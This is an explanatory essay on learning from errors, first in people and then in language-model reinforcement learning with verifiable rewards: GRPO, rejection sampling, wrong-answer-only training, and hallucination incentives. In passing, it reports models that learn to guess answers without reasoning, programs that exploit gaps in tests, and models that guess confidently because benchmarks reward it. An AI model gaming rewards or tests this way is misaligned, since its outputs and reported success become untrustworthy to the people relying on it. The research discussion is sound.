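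People who were free to make errors did slightly worse during training, by 0.15. They did better on later tasks, by 0.20 when the tasks resembled the training and by 0.80 when they required a new solution. Error management training is therefore most useful where nobody can write the instructions in advance. Trainees in these studies differed in how much they explored as well as in how they felt about errors, but Keith and Frese found that encouraging errors had a benefit beyond that of exploration. The errors in these studies were also harmless, unlike those a trainee might make on a hospital ward.

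### Fear of failure at school

Studies of pupils are less clear. Nathaniel von der Embse and colleagues reviewed 238 studies in 2018 and found that pupils who were more anxious about tests tended to get lower marks and test scores, though the association was modest. Weak pupils have good reason to worry, so part of the association probably arises because bad marks cause anxiety.

Results from the OECD's 2018 PISA survey of 15-year-olds are hard to reconcile with the view that fear of failure always damages learning. Pupils reported whether failing made them worry about what others thought of them, doubt their plans for the future or fear that they lacked talent. Across OECD countries, those who feared failure more scored higher in reading on average, but were less satisfied with their lives. Ambitious pupils may fear failure more, so this doesn't show that fear helped them read.

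An experiment that reduced only dread would be better evidence. In 2011 Gerardo Ramirez and Sian Beilock reported that students did better in a mathematics test if they first spent ten minutes writing about their worries. When other researchers repeated one of the 2011 experiments with a larger sample, in a project published in 2018, the benefit didn't appear.

Anxiety seems to change what people learn from. In one task, people guess whether each of four pictures predicts rain or sun. For two pictures, a right guess earns 25 points and a wrong one earns nothing, while for the other two, a wrong guess loses 25 points and a right one earns nothing. *Generalized Anxiety Disorder and Social Anxiety Disorder, but Not Panic Anxiety Disorder* uses this task and links generalised and social anxiety to greater sensitivity to the losses. Learning quickly what to avoid doesn't necessarily make someone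 better at finding what works.

*Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems* links the physical symptoms of anxiety to poorer learning, but does not show that anxiety caused it. Its models also account for people's common tendency to learn less from bad results than from good ones. They do this by multiplying the learning rate after an error by 1 − η, where η lies between 0 and 1. If the usual rate is 0.2 and η is 0.5, the rate after an error is 0.1, so the error moves the learner's estimate half as far.

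Some people seem to make good use of dread. In 1986, Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described a strategy they called defensive pessimism. Before an exam or a speech, defensive pessimists expect the worst, imagine in detail what could go wrong, and prepare for it. They usually do about as well as optimists, but they did worse when experimenters reassured them that they would do well. In a later experiment with darts, defensive pessimists threw better after imagining mistakes and how to correct them than after a relaxation exercise, while optimists did better after relaxing.

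These people were probably already anxious, and the strategy gave them something to do about it. The experiments suggest that a teacher shouldn't try to talk them out of their worries, but give no reason to make calm pupils anxious, since the optimists did equally well without anxiety.

### Dangerous work and careless work

The best case for fear of error comes from jobs in which a mistake can kill, such as those in an operating theatre or a nuclear power station. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, say these organisations are preoccupied with failure and treat small lapses as signs that something is wrong.

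Fear of an accident can conflict with fear of punishment. A pilot who is afraid of crashing has a reason to report a confusing runway sign, but may keep quiet for fear of losing a licence. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States report mistakes and near misses. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspension, as long as the violation involved no crime or accident. Aviation therefore takes errors extremely seriously but does not punish many of the people who make them.

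Dangerous workplaces may still need penalties. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 California firms that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar firms that they hadn't chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspectors can fine firms but also tell them what is wrong, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. It does show that outside checks with penalties attached can make work safer. The penalties also fell on the firm, which can buy a guard for a machine, rather than on the injured worker.

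Removing every consequence can make people careless. Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli reported in 2023 that beyond a certain level, psychological safety stopped helping and was associated with poorer performance on routine work. Holding teams collectively accountable for their results reduced the problem. Similarly, some of the fundraising callers cheated more when they thought nobody was checking. People doing routine work usually know what to do already, so they learn less from experimenting and have more to gain from cutting corners.

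The evidence therefore supports making people aware of their errors in nearly every kind of task, especially when someone also explains what they should have done. The support for penalties is narrower. They help when the problem is a lack of effort, managers can observe the behavior they want to discourage, and workers can't easily hide it. In those cases, losing a reward is often enough. Fear has the weakest support. It does the most harm when people have to learn something new or report their own mistakes. Even in dangerous or routine work, the benefits seem to come from attention and accountability, which don't require fear.

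## What wrong answers contribute to the training of language models

Researchers can remove either the wrong answers or the right ones from a language model's training and see what changes, which is hard to do with pupils. Their experiments concern one sense of "negative signal", an update that makes an output less likely.

### Rewards from a checker

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can lead to different answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers each question several times and a checker marks every answer right or wrong. The checker compares the final result with a known solution for a mathematics problem, and can run the code for a programming problem. According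 to *F-GRPO* (2026), a right answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 or −1. Training then makes right answers more probable, wrong ones less probable, or both.

Because the checker evaluates only the final result, every token in an answer gets the same reward. A solution with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth scores as low as gibberish.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, compares each answer with the others to the same question. If the answers earn rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of answer i is

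Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. The group average serves as the baseline. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right, with rewards of 1 and 0. The average is 0.25, so before scaling each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, turns these into +1.73 and −0.58. If wrong answers earned −1 instead of 0, the differences from the average would double, but so would the standard deviation, and the advantages would come out the same.

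| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer, before scaling | Advantage of each wrong answer, before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In GRPO, a wrong answer is penalized only if another answer in its group is right, and it is penalized most when nearly all the others are right. When every answer in the group is wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. With graded scores, whether an answer is reinforced or penalized also depends on the rest of the group. An answer that scores 0.7 is reinforced in a group that averages 0.5 and penalized in one that averages 0.8.

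### Learning from successes alone

The simplest way to train without penalties is rejection sampling. The model answers each question several times, the training program discards the wrong answers, and the model learns to imitate the right ones as if a person had written them. The improved model then answers more questions, and the cycle repeats. *BRiTE* (2025) lists methods of this kind going back to 2021. In the policy-gradient formula, they correspond to a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline, so wrong answers add nothing to the update.

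In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much is lost by discarding wrong answers. They trained two models on questions from a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four answers per question, and averaged each model's accuracy over three test sets. They compared two versions of rejection sampling, RAFT and RAFT++, with Reinforce, the basic policy-gradient method, which used rewards of +1 and −1. RAFT was the plain version, while RAFT++ also corrected for changes in the model as it trained on a batch of answers and limited the size of each update.

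| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT (right answers only) | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ (right answers only) | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce without all-right or all-wrong groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++, which learned only from correct answers, came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the first model and 0.8 on the second. It also beat Reinforce on both, although Reinforce learned from wrong answers as well.

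Xiong and colleagues traced much of Reinforce's trouble to questions on which all four answers were wrong. Reinforce penalizes all four, which pushes the model away from everything it tried without favouring anything better. GRPO skips such questions because every answer's advantage is zero. When the researchers removed these questions, and those with only right answers, from Reinforce's training, it did as well as GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, made little difference. So a good part of GRPO's better performance came from leaving out some wrong answers.

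Rejection sampling did have a weakness. It improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds and then fell behind, as the model's entropy dropped. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π log π

The entropy of a model's next-token predictions is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. A model with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so it stops finding new solutions to learn from. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) attributes the loss of entropy in reinforcement learning mainly to highly rewarded answers.

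Training a model only to imitate right answers can also fail to distinguish a better model from a worse one. Suppose two models both give a worked solution in the training data a probability of 50%. One gives the other 50% to a different correct solution, and the second gives it to a mistake. Training that only measures the probability of the worked solution scores the two models equally. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) proves that such training can select the worse model. Adding a term based on entropy to the training objective improved accuracy in mathematics and programming without using wrong answers.

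### Training on wrong answers only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models only on their right answers and others only on their wrong ones. In the title, "negative reinforcement" means penalising wrong answers. The models trained only on wrong answers never received an update that directly favoured a correct one.

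The models trained on the 7,500 problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics, and generated eight answers to each. Zhu and colleagues started with two models from the Qwen family and added a third, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the published version. For comparison, they trained models with GRPO and with PPO, an older method in which a second network estimates the baseline.

The measure of success was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, its chance of success is 10% in one try and 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% in eight. Models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@8. A model that always solves half the problems and never the others scores 50% on both. A model that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is 99.6%.

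To reduce the effect of luck, Zhu and colleagues drew a larger number of answers, n, and counted the right ones, c. The estimate for each problem is then one minus the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one right answer in four and k = 2, this gives 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on the AIME 2025, a harder competition, were:

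| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

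With one try at each MATH problem, models trained only on wrong answers did nearly as well as those trained with the standard methods. Training only on right answers also helped with one try, but with four or more tries the resulting model did worse than the model before training. It had become better at the solutions it was already likely to produce and had lost others. The AIME results are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is a single problem.

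Wrong-only training brought the smaller Qwen3-4B to 94.0% on MATH in one try and 98.0% in 64, against 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. Right-only training didn't improve the model, and it made pass@k significantly worse on MATH and the AMC23 competition. But Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the researchers switched it off for training. With thinking mode on, the untrained model already scored 94.5% and 97.8% on MATH, so training mostly recovered an ability the model showed in that mode.

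Throughout training, the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained only on wrong answers kept its entropy close to the original level, while the entropy of the version trained only on right answers fell quickly. All the methods included a small entropy bonus, so wrong-only training was not the only thing encouraging variety. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates of wrong-only training, but not with the mixture that gave right answers a tenth of the weight.

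### Where the probability goes

Penalizing wrong answers can make a language model's right answers more common even if it is never rewarded for them, because token probabilities add up to one, and whatever probability a penalty takes from one token goes to the rest.

A language model computes a number called a logit, z, for each token, and converts the logits into probabilities:

πᵥ = exp(zᵥ) / Σ exp(z)

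If the model has just picked token y, then log π_y = z_y − log Σ exp(z). Raising z_y by a small amount changes this by 1 − π_y times that amount, and raising the logit of any other token v changes it by −πᵥ. An update with advantage A and step size α therefore changes the logits by

αA(1 − π_y) for the token the model picked

−αAπᵥ for every other token v

When the advantage A is negative, the update lowers the logit of the chosen token y and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability of y, π_y, instead of its logarithm. This multiplies every change by π_y but divides the increases among the other tokens in the same proportions.

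Suppose a model can begin a solution with one of three tokens. A leads to a wrong answer, while B and C start two different correct methods. The model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With a step size of 1 and an advantage of +1 or −1, a single update has these effects:

| Update | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Penalty for A | 44% | 44% | 12% | 0.98 |
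| Reward for B | 32% | 59% | 9% | 0.89 |
| Reward for C | 41% | 28% | 31% | 1.08 |
| Penalty for C | 71% | 26% | 3% | 0.69 |

Penalizing A changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. A loses 16 percentage points of probability, of which B gets 14 and C gets 2. B and C are both correct methods, and B, which was already more likely, gains more. Rewarding B makes it much more likely but takes probability from C. After many such updates, the model may stop using C.

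The last row shows how penalizing a wrong answer can do harm. Suppose the model starts with C and makes an arithmetic mistake later. The checker marks the answer wrong, so the training program penalizes C along with the rest of the answer. Most of the probability that C loses goes to A, the only bad choice of the three.

Penalties don't always preserve variety, and rewards don't always reduce it, because the effect also depends on whether the token was common or rare. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same pattern in a real model. Entropy rose when they put more weight on rare tokens in right answers or common tokens in wrong ones. It fell when they put more weight on common tokens in right answers or rare tokens in wrong ones.

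Zhu and colleagues point to two other useful properties of the penalty. If the model is 99% sure of a token, such as the next word of a stock phrase, the factor 1 − π_y is only 0.01, so the penalty hardly changes the token's logit. Once the model stops making mistakes on a question, wrong-only training on that question no longer changes the model, while right-only training keeps making the same answers more likely.

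Still, the formulas lead to a surprising conclusion. The probability of a right answer is one minus the probability of a wrong one, so raising the first and lowering the second are the same objective. In the example, a right-only learner picks B 30% of the time and C 10% of the time, and its average change to the logits of A, B and C is

0.3 × (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) + 0.1 × (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9) = (−0.24, +0.18, +0.06)

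A wrong-only learner picks A 60% of the time, and its average change is

0.6 × (−0.4, +0.3, +0.1) = (−0.24, +0.18, +0.06)

The two are identical. With unlimited samples and a fresh set for each update, right-only and wrong-only training would do the same thing.

The two learners differ in real training, which uses only a few samples. The right-only learner makes C less likely whenever it picks B, so it needs to pick C from time to time to make up the loss. A run of bad luck can therefore make C rarer and rarer, as in the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues found with levers. The wrong-only learner raises both B and C every time it picks A. Training programs also usually reuse a batch of answers for several updates and adjust for the length of each answer, which makes the two learners differ further. Right answers could reveal the same direction for learning as wrong ones, but wrong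 answers are valuable here because they make learning less dependent on which right answers happen to turn up.

### Models that need both

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and concluded that the success of wrong-only training was "limited to certain models". Their baseline was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses both right and wrong answers.

Training on only right answers or only wrong answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, but training on both worked better. Wrong-only training roughly matched DAPO when the model had 32 tries. Training on either kind alone worsened a version of Qwen that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

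The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in a different way under each scheme. With right answers only, its reward dropped sharply and then recovered, because the model had learned to guess the answer without working it out. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful solution, and this scheme has no penalty for wrong guesses. With wrong answers only, the reward went up and down without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text. The formula for the logits shows how this can happen. Each penalty gives a little probability to every other token, including thousands that make no sense in context, and there are no rewards to shift probability back to sensible ones.

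Tang and colleagues also counted how many of the short word sequences in each answer were new. Training only on wrong answers produced the most new sequences, and training only on right answers produced the fewest. They take this as evidence that wrong answers help a model discover new ways to reason. But garbled text also contains many new sequences, so a high count could reflect either new reasoning or nonsense.

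In later experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the ratio between the weights on right and wrong answers mattered more than their size. The best results on problems outside the training set came from giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues had given them a tenth of the weight, but didn't claim that this was the best ratio.

### Penalties for good steps

Right and wrong solutions to the same problem often share many steps. They may define the same variables and set up the same equation before an error appears in one of them. Penalizing the whole wrong answer therefore also penalizes its correct steps.

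Penalizing a wrong answer also penalizes the correct steps in it. GRPO partly corrects for this because the advantages in a group add up to zero. In a group with 2 right answers out of 8, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so an opening that all eight share gets 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, before any adjustment for length. But a correct step that appears in one right answer and five wrong ones gets 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.5, so it becomes less likely. If right answers instead have a weight of +0.1 and wrong ones −1, the shared opening gets 0.2 − 6 = −5.8. The factor 1 − π_y makes this penalty small only if the model is nearly certain of the opening.

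Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, tried to penalize wrong answers more precisely. A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers that depends on the context. Their method finds the main directions in which these lists vary across tokens from right answers, then measures how much of each token in a wrong answer lies outside those directions. Tokens that resemble those in right answers by this measure get a reduced penalty, and the others get the full penalty.

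On six sets of mathematics problems, the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B was 42.9% before training, 53.1% with GRPO and 57.0% with the new method. Zhu and colleagues' weighted method, which gives right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, reached 52.1%. The new method's gain over the weighted one was smaller on a model with 1.7 billion parameters (48.6% against 47.5%) and on one with 8 billion (64.7% against 61.9%). Although Lin and colleagues call the weighted method "negative sample reinforcement", their comparison didn't include training on wrong answers alone. The results suggest that penalties work better when they spare what right and wrong answers share. However, similarity to a right answer is only a rough guide to whether a step is correct, because a plausible mistake can also look similar.

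### When only failures are certain

In the mathematics experiments, the checker had the correct answer, but many checks used in practice can only find faults. If a program fails a test, it has a bug, but passing two or three tests doesn't show that it works.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably failing or passing a few tests shows whether a program is wrong or right. On the CodeContests programming problems, training used an average of 1.9 tests per problem, while the full set had 12. Every Qwen3-4B program that failed the smaller set of tests was wrong, but so were 21% of those that passed. On another set of problems, TACO, 65% of the programs that passed were wrong. Rewarding programs for passing would reinforce all of these faulty ones, including any that exploit gaps in the tests.

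They therefore train only on failures, with two safeguards. The first reduces the penalty as an answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. At their settings, the penalty halves once the whole answer is about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times less likely. For an answer of 500 tokens, this means that each token has become only about 2% less likely on average.

The second safeguard multiplies each penalty by the share of answers in the group that passed. If a fraction p of the answers fail, the total penalty is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when half fail and zero when all do. The reasoning is the same as for Xiong and colleagues' finding about all-wrong groups. When no answer has passed, there is no evidence that the model has a better answer to shift probability toward. Passing answers earn no reward, but they affect the size of each penalty, so the method still uses some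 positive information.

On CodeContests, with the full set of tests as the judge, Qwen3-4B solved:

| Training | 1 try | 16 tries | 512 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Both, with passing answers at a tenth of the weight | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| Negative-only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Despite its faulty rewards, GRPO is much better for someone who wants a single program, but negative-only training is better for someone who can generate hundreds of programs and test them thoroughly.

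The models had trained on the problems in this table, although without the full tests. Xu and colleagues also tested the trained models on three other sets of programming problems, with 16 tries each. The negative-only model averaged 29.5%, compared with 23.7% before training and 23.3% after GRPO, so its gains didn't come only from having seen the problems.

Even with the safeguards, negative-only training doesn't stay stable indefinitely. Xu and colleagues warn that long training with any method dominated by penalties can make entropy diverge, meaning the model spreads its probability ever more widely until its output loses coherence. They limited training to 150 steps, monitored the entropy, and used the last version saved before it diverged. Training only on right answers tends to have the opposite effect, making the model repeat itself.

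### Questions without a right answer

A patient's question to a doctor can have many good answers, so a checker can't simply mark each one right or wrong. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such questions using Qwen3-8B and two collections of medical questions. They scored each answer by combining its format, its overlap in wording with a reference answer, its relevance in meaning, and another language model's rating of the reasoning. An answer counted as positive if it scored at least the average for its group and negative otherwise, so a "wrong" answer could still be quite good.

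On one collection, called CMD, the results on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

| Training | Overlap in wording | Relevance | Rating by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above-average answers only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| Below-average answers only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |
| GRPO | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |

On CMD, training on below-average answers gave the best scores for wording and relevance but by far the worst rating, while training on above-average answers did the reverse. On RJUA, the differences were smaller and GRPO had the highest rating. Unlike in mathematics, the choice of training affected which kind of quality improved. The average of the three measures does not reflect this, since on CMD it was 0.539 both for GRPO and for training on above-average answers.

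Zeng and colleagues report that a ratio of about 1 to 5, in favour of negative answers, worked best. They reached this ratio both by raising the weight on negative answers and by lowering the weight on positive ones. But their comparison of ratios on RJUA covers only wording and relevance, the measures on which negative answers had helped most on CMD. The scores also vary erratically with the ratio. The wording score was 0.322 at 1 to 10 and 0.263 at 1 to 20, but 0.327 with no positive answers. The experiments therefore support using both kinds of answer, but provide only weak evidence for a ratio of 1 to 5.

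### Starting from nothing

All these models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before they received any penalties. During this stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in existing text, and each update makes the token that a person wrote more likely. Before Zhu and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 96.9% of the MATH test problems in 256 tries. Training only on its wrong answers left that figure unchanged but raised its single-try success rate from 63.2% to 75.7%. So on MATH, the training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and didn't extend the range of problems it could solve.

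Negative-only training on CodeContests appeared to extend the range of problems a model could solve. With 512 tries per problem, the trained model solved 40 problems that the original hadn't and failed on only 2 that the original had solved. But a model that fails 512 times may still give the right answer a probability of 1 in 5,000. Training could have just made such rare answers common enough to observe, rather than adding new ones.

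A penalty on one answer passes its probability to the others in proportion to what they already have, so an answer with almost none gains almost nothing. If a learner chooses among 1,000 equally likely answers, of which one is right, a penalty that completely removed a wrong answer would raise the right one's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999. After 500 such penalties it would still be only 1 in 500. With two possible answers, one such penalty would leave only the right answer. A written solution to a mathematics problem is much closer to the first case, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. A neural network can do better than this calculation suggests, because a penalty for one answer also affects similar ones, but the similar ones may not all be wrong.

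A related problem with rewarding success is that the learner must succeed before it can earn a reward. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of including a right one. At 1% the chance is about 8%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is less than 0.1%. When every answer in the group is wrong, rejection sampling yields no examples to imitate and GRPO has no reward differences to use. Training only on wrong answers, without safeguards, still updates the model, but Xiong and colleagues found such all-wrong groups harmful.

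Developers usually solve this problem by providing successes from elsewhere. STaR, a method from 2022, gave the model the correct answer to a hard problem and had it write a solution that led there. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a stronger model's right solutions, then added its wrong ones, which developers usually throw away. With 131,000 solutions in total, the small model reached 83.1% on a set of 500 MATH problems, matching a model of the same size trained on 800,000. A designer could also start with easier problems or give partial credit for progress. Without any of these, a learner facing a large number of possible answers would have to find its first success by luck, and until then it could learn from penalties only what to avoid.

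## Whether AI systems need a penalty for error, or a fear of it

People sometimes say that language models make things up because they have nothing to lose. A doctor who invents a dose can lose a licence, while a chatbot that invents one simply moves on to the next question. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. People who lose nothing by being wrong become careless.
2. A language model that learns from rewards is a learner of the same kind.
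3. A model that loses nothing by being wrong will therefore be careless too.
4. Fear of loss is what keeps people careful, so the model needs something to fear.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a case close to the first three steps. It compares a model to a student who guesses in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. People learn to admit uncertainty outside school, where someone who makes up a friend's birthday is soon embarrassed, but models are in effect always sitting an exam. The paper doesn't take the fourth step and instead proposes a different marking scheme.

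The first premise is true of some people and some kinds of work. When a fundraising company seemed to be checking fewer calls, some callers cheated more, but many didn't. People who cut corners usually gain something by it, such as money or saved effort. A model guesses because guesses are sometimes right, and it gains nothing from saving effort unless its developer penalizes it for every token it writes.

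The second premise doesn't account for how the guessing starts. In pretraining, a model learns to follow "was born on" with a date, because people nearly always do. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can learn to make errors this way even if its training text contains none. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Nobody has rewarded or punished the model at this stage, so a missing penalty can't have started the habit, though it could explain why later training doesn't remove it.

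### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −k and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when

p > k/(1 + k)

If k is 0, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. If k is 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. In general, if a right answer scores R, abstaining scores A and a wrong answer scores W, with R > A ≥ W, the threshold is (A − W)/(R − W).

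| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

The scores of 4, 3 and 0 are the scores of 1, 0 and −3 with 3 added to each, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best choice. An error has to score less than an abstention, but its score doesn't have to be negative. A negative score isn't enough either. In the last row, an error and "I don't know" get the same penalty, so the model loses nothing by guessing.

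The programmer must also add the 3 to the score for abstaining. A programmer who gave 4 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but forgot to record a score for "I don't know", would again be rewarding every guess.

Most tests of language models use the scheme in the first row. Of ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models, so this marking can favour models that guess, even if nobody trains on the test itself. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores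 slightly higher on accuracy.

### Training a model to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these schemes by training models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. The training used GRPO, which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. In the binary scheme, a right answer received 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", received −1. In the three-level scheme, "I don't know" received 0 instead.

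Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and two answers are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". Under the binary scheme, the average reward is −0.5, and the abstention and each error have the same advantage of −0.5 before scaling. Under the three-level scheme, the average is −0.375, so the abstention has an advantage of +0.375 and each error has one of −0.625. The update therefore makes "I don't know" more likely, even though its reward was zero.

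If five answers had been right and two wrong, the abstention would have had an advantage of −0.375. Under Wei and colleagues' formula, abstention is penalised only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, as a threshold of 50% should produce. However, they describe it as penalised whenever the group contains a right answer.

They also varied the reward for abstaining. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could consult retrieved documents, were:

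| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

All four trained models received −1 for every error, but their behaviour depended on how much higher the reward for abstaining was. Because GRPO compares rewards only within a group, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would have produced the same updates as 1, 0 and −1. The models could therefore have learned the same caution without any negative rewards, though the updates would still have made their wrong answers less likely.

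Caution reduces right answers as well as errors. Compared with binary training, the three-level scheme reduced errors by 20.1 percentage points and right answers by 3.7 points. Raising the reward for abstaining to +0.5 reduced errors by another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1 points. This increase is worthwhile only if an error does at least about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

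The loss of correct answers can be larger on unfamiliar questions. Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, without giving it retrieved documents. Three-level training cut its errors from 76.7% to 5.3%, but it also cut its correct answers by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

A model can also learn to abstain without any penalty. Wei and colleagues tested one such method for comparison. The model tried each training question 256 times, and if it never succeeded, the researchers replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". The model then learned to imitate all the reference answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, it got 83.0% right before this training and 2.4% afterwards, when it said it didn't know 91.3% of the time. It had learned to abstain even on many problems it had solved before. The model from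 three-level training abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. This is only one way of teaching abstention by imitation, but the comparison suggests that a model benefits from feedback on its own attempts.

Wei and colleagues also cite two methods published in 2026 that reward a model for expressing its confidence accurately. One standard formula for scoring stated confidence is

1 − (q − y)²

where q is the confidence the model states and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average and stating 100% earns only 0.70. The score always lies between 0 and 1, so this too discourages false certainty without a negative number.

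### Announcing the stakes

A developer can also put the marking scheme into the question. Kalai and colleagues propose an instruction that tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, because an error costs t/(1 − t) points. (At t = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3. Their 2025 paper lists 2, which seems to be a slip, and the 2026 paper has 3.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) reports a test of a simple precaution on SimpleQA, using four leading models of late 2025. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When the question didn't mention the marking scheme, the precaution lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but the reported scores imply that its errors fell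 from 44% to 14%.

Stating the scheme changed the models' behaviour even without the precaution. With one point for a right answer and minus one for an error, the average scores per question were:

| Model | Scheme not stated | Scheme stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

These models received only an instruction, without retraining or punishment for mistakes. The instruction offered half credit for abstaining, which sets the same 50% threshold as the penalty would, and a small test that used penalty wording instead gave similar results. At least for these models, a sentence about the stakes had some of the effect that fear is supposed to have in the argument by analogy.

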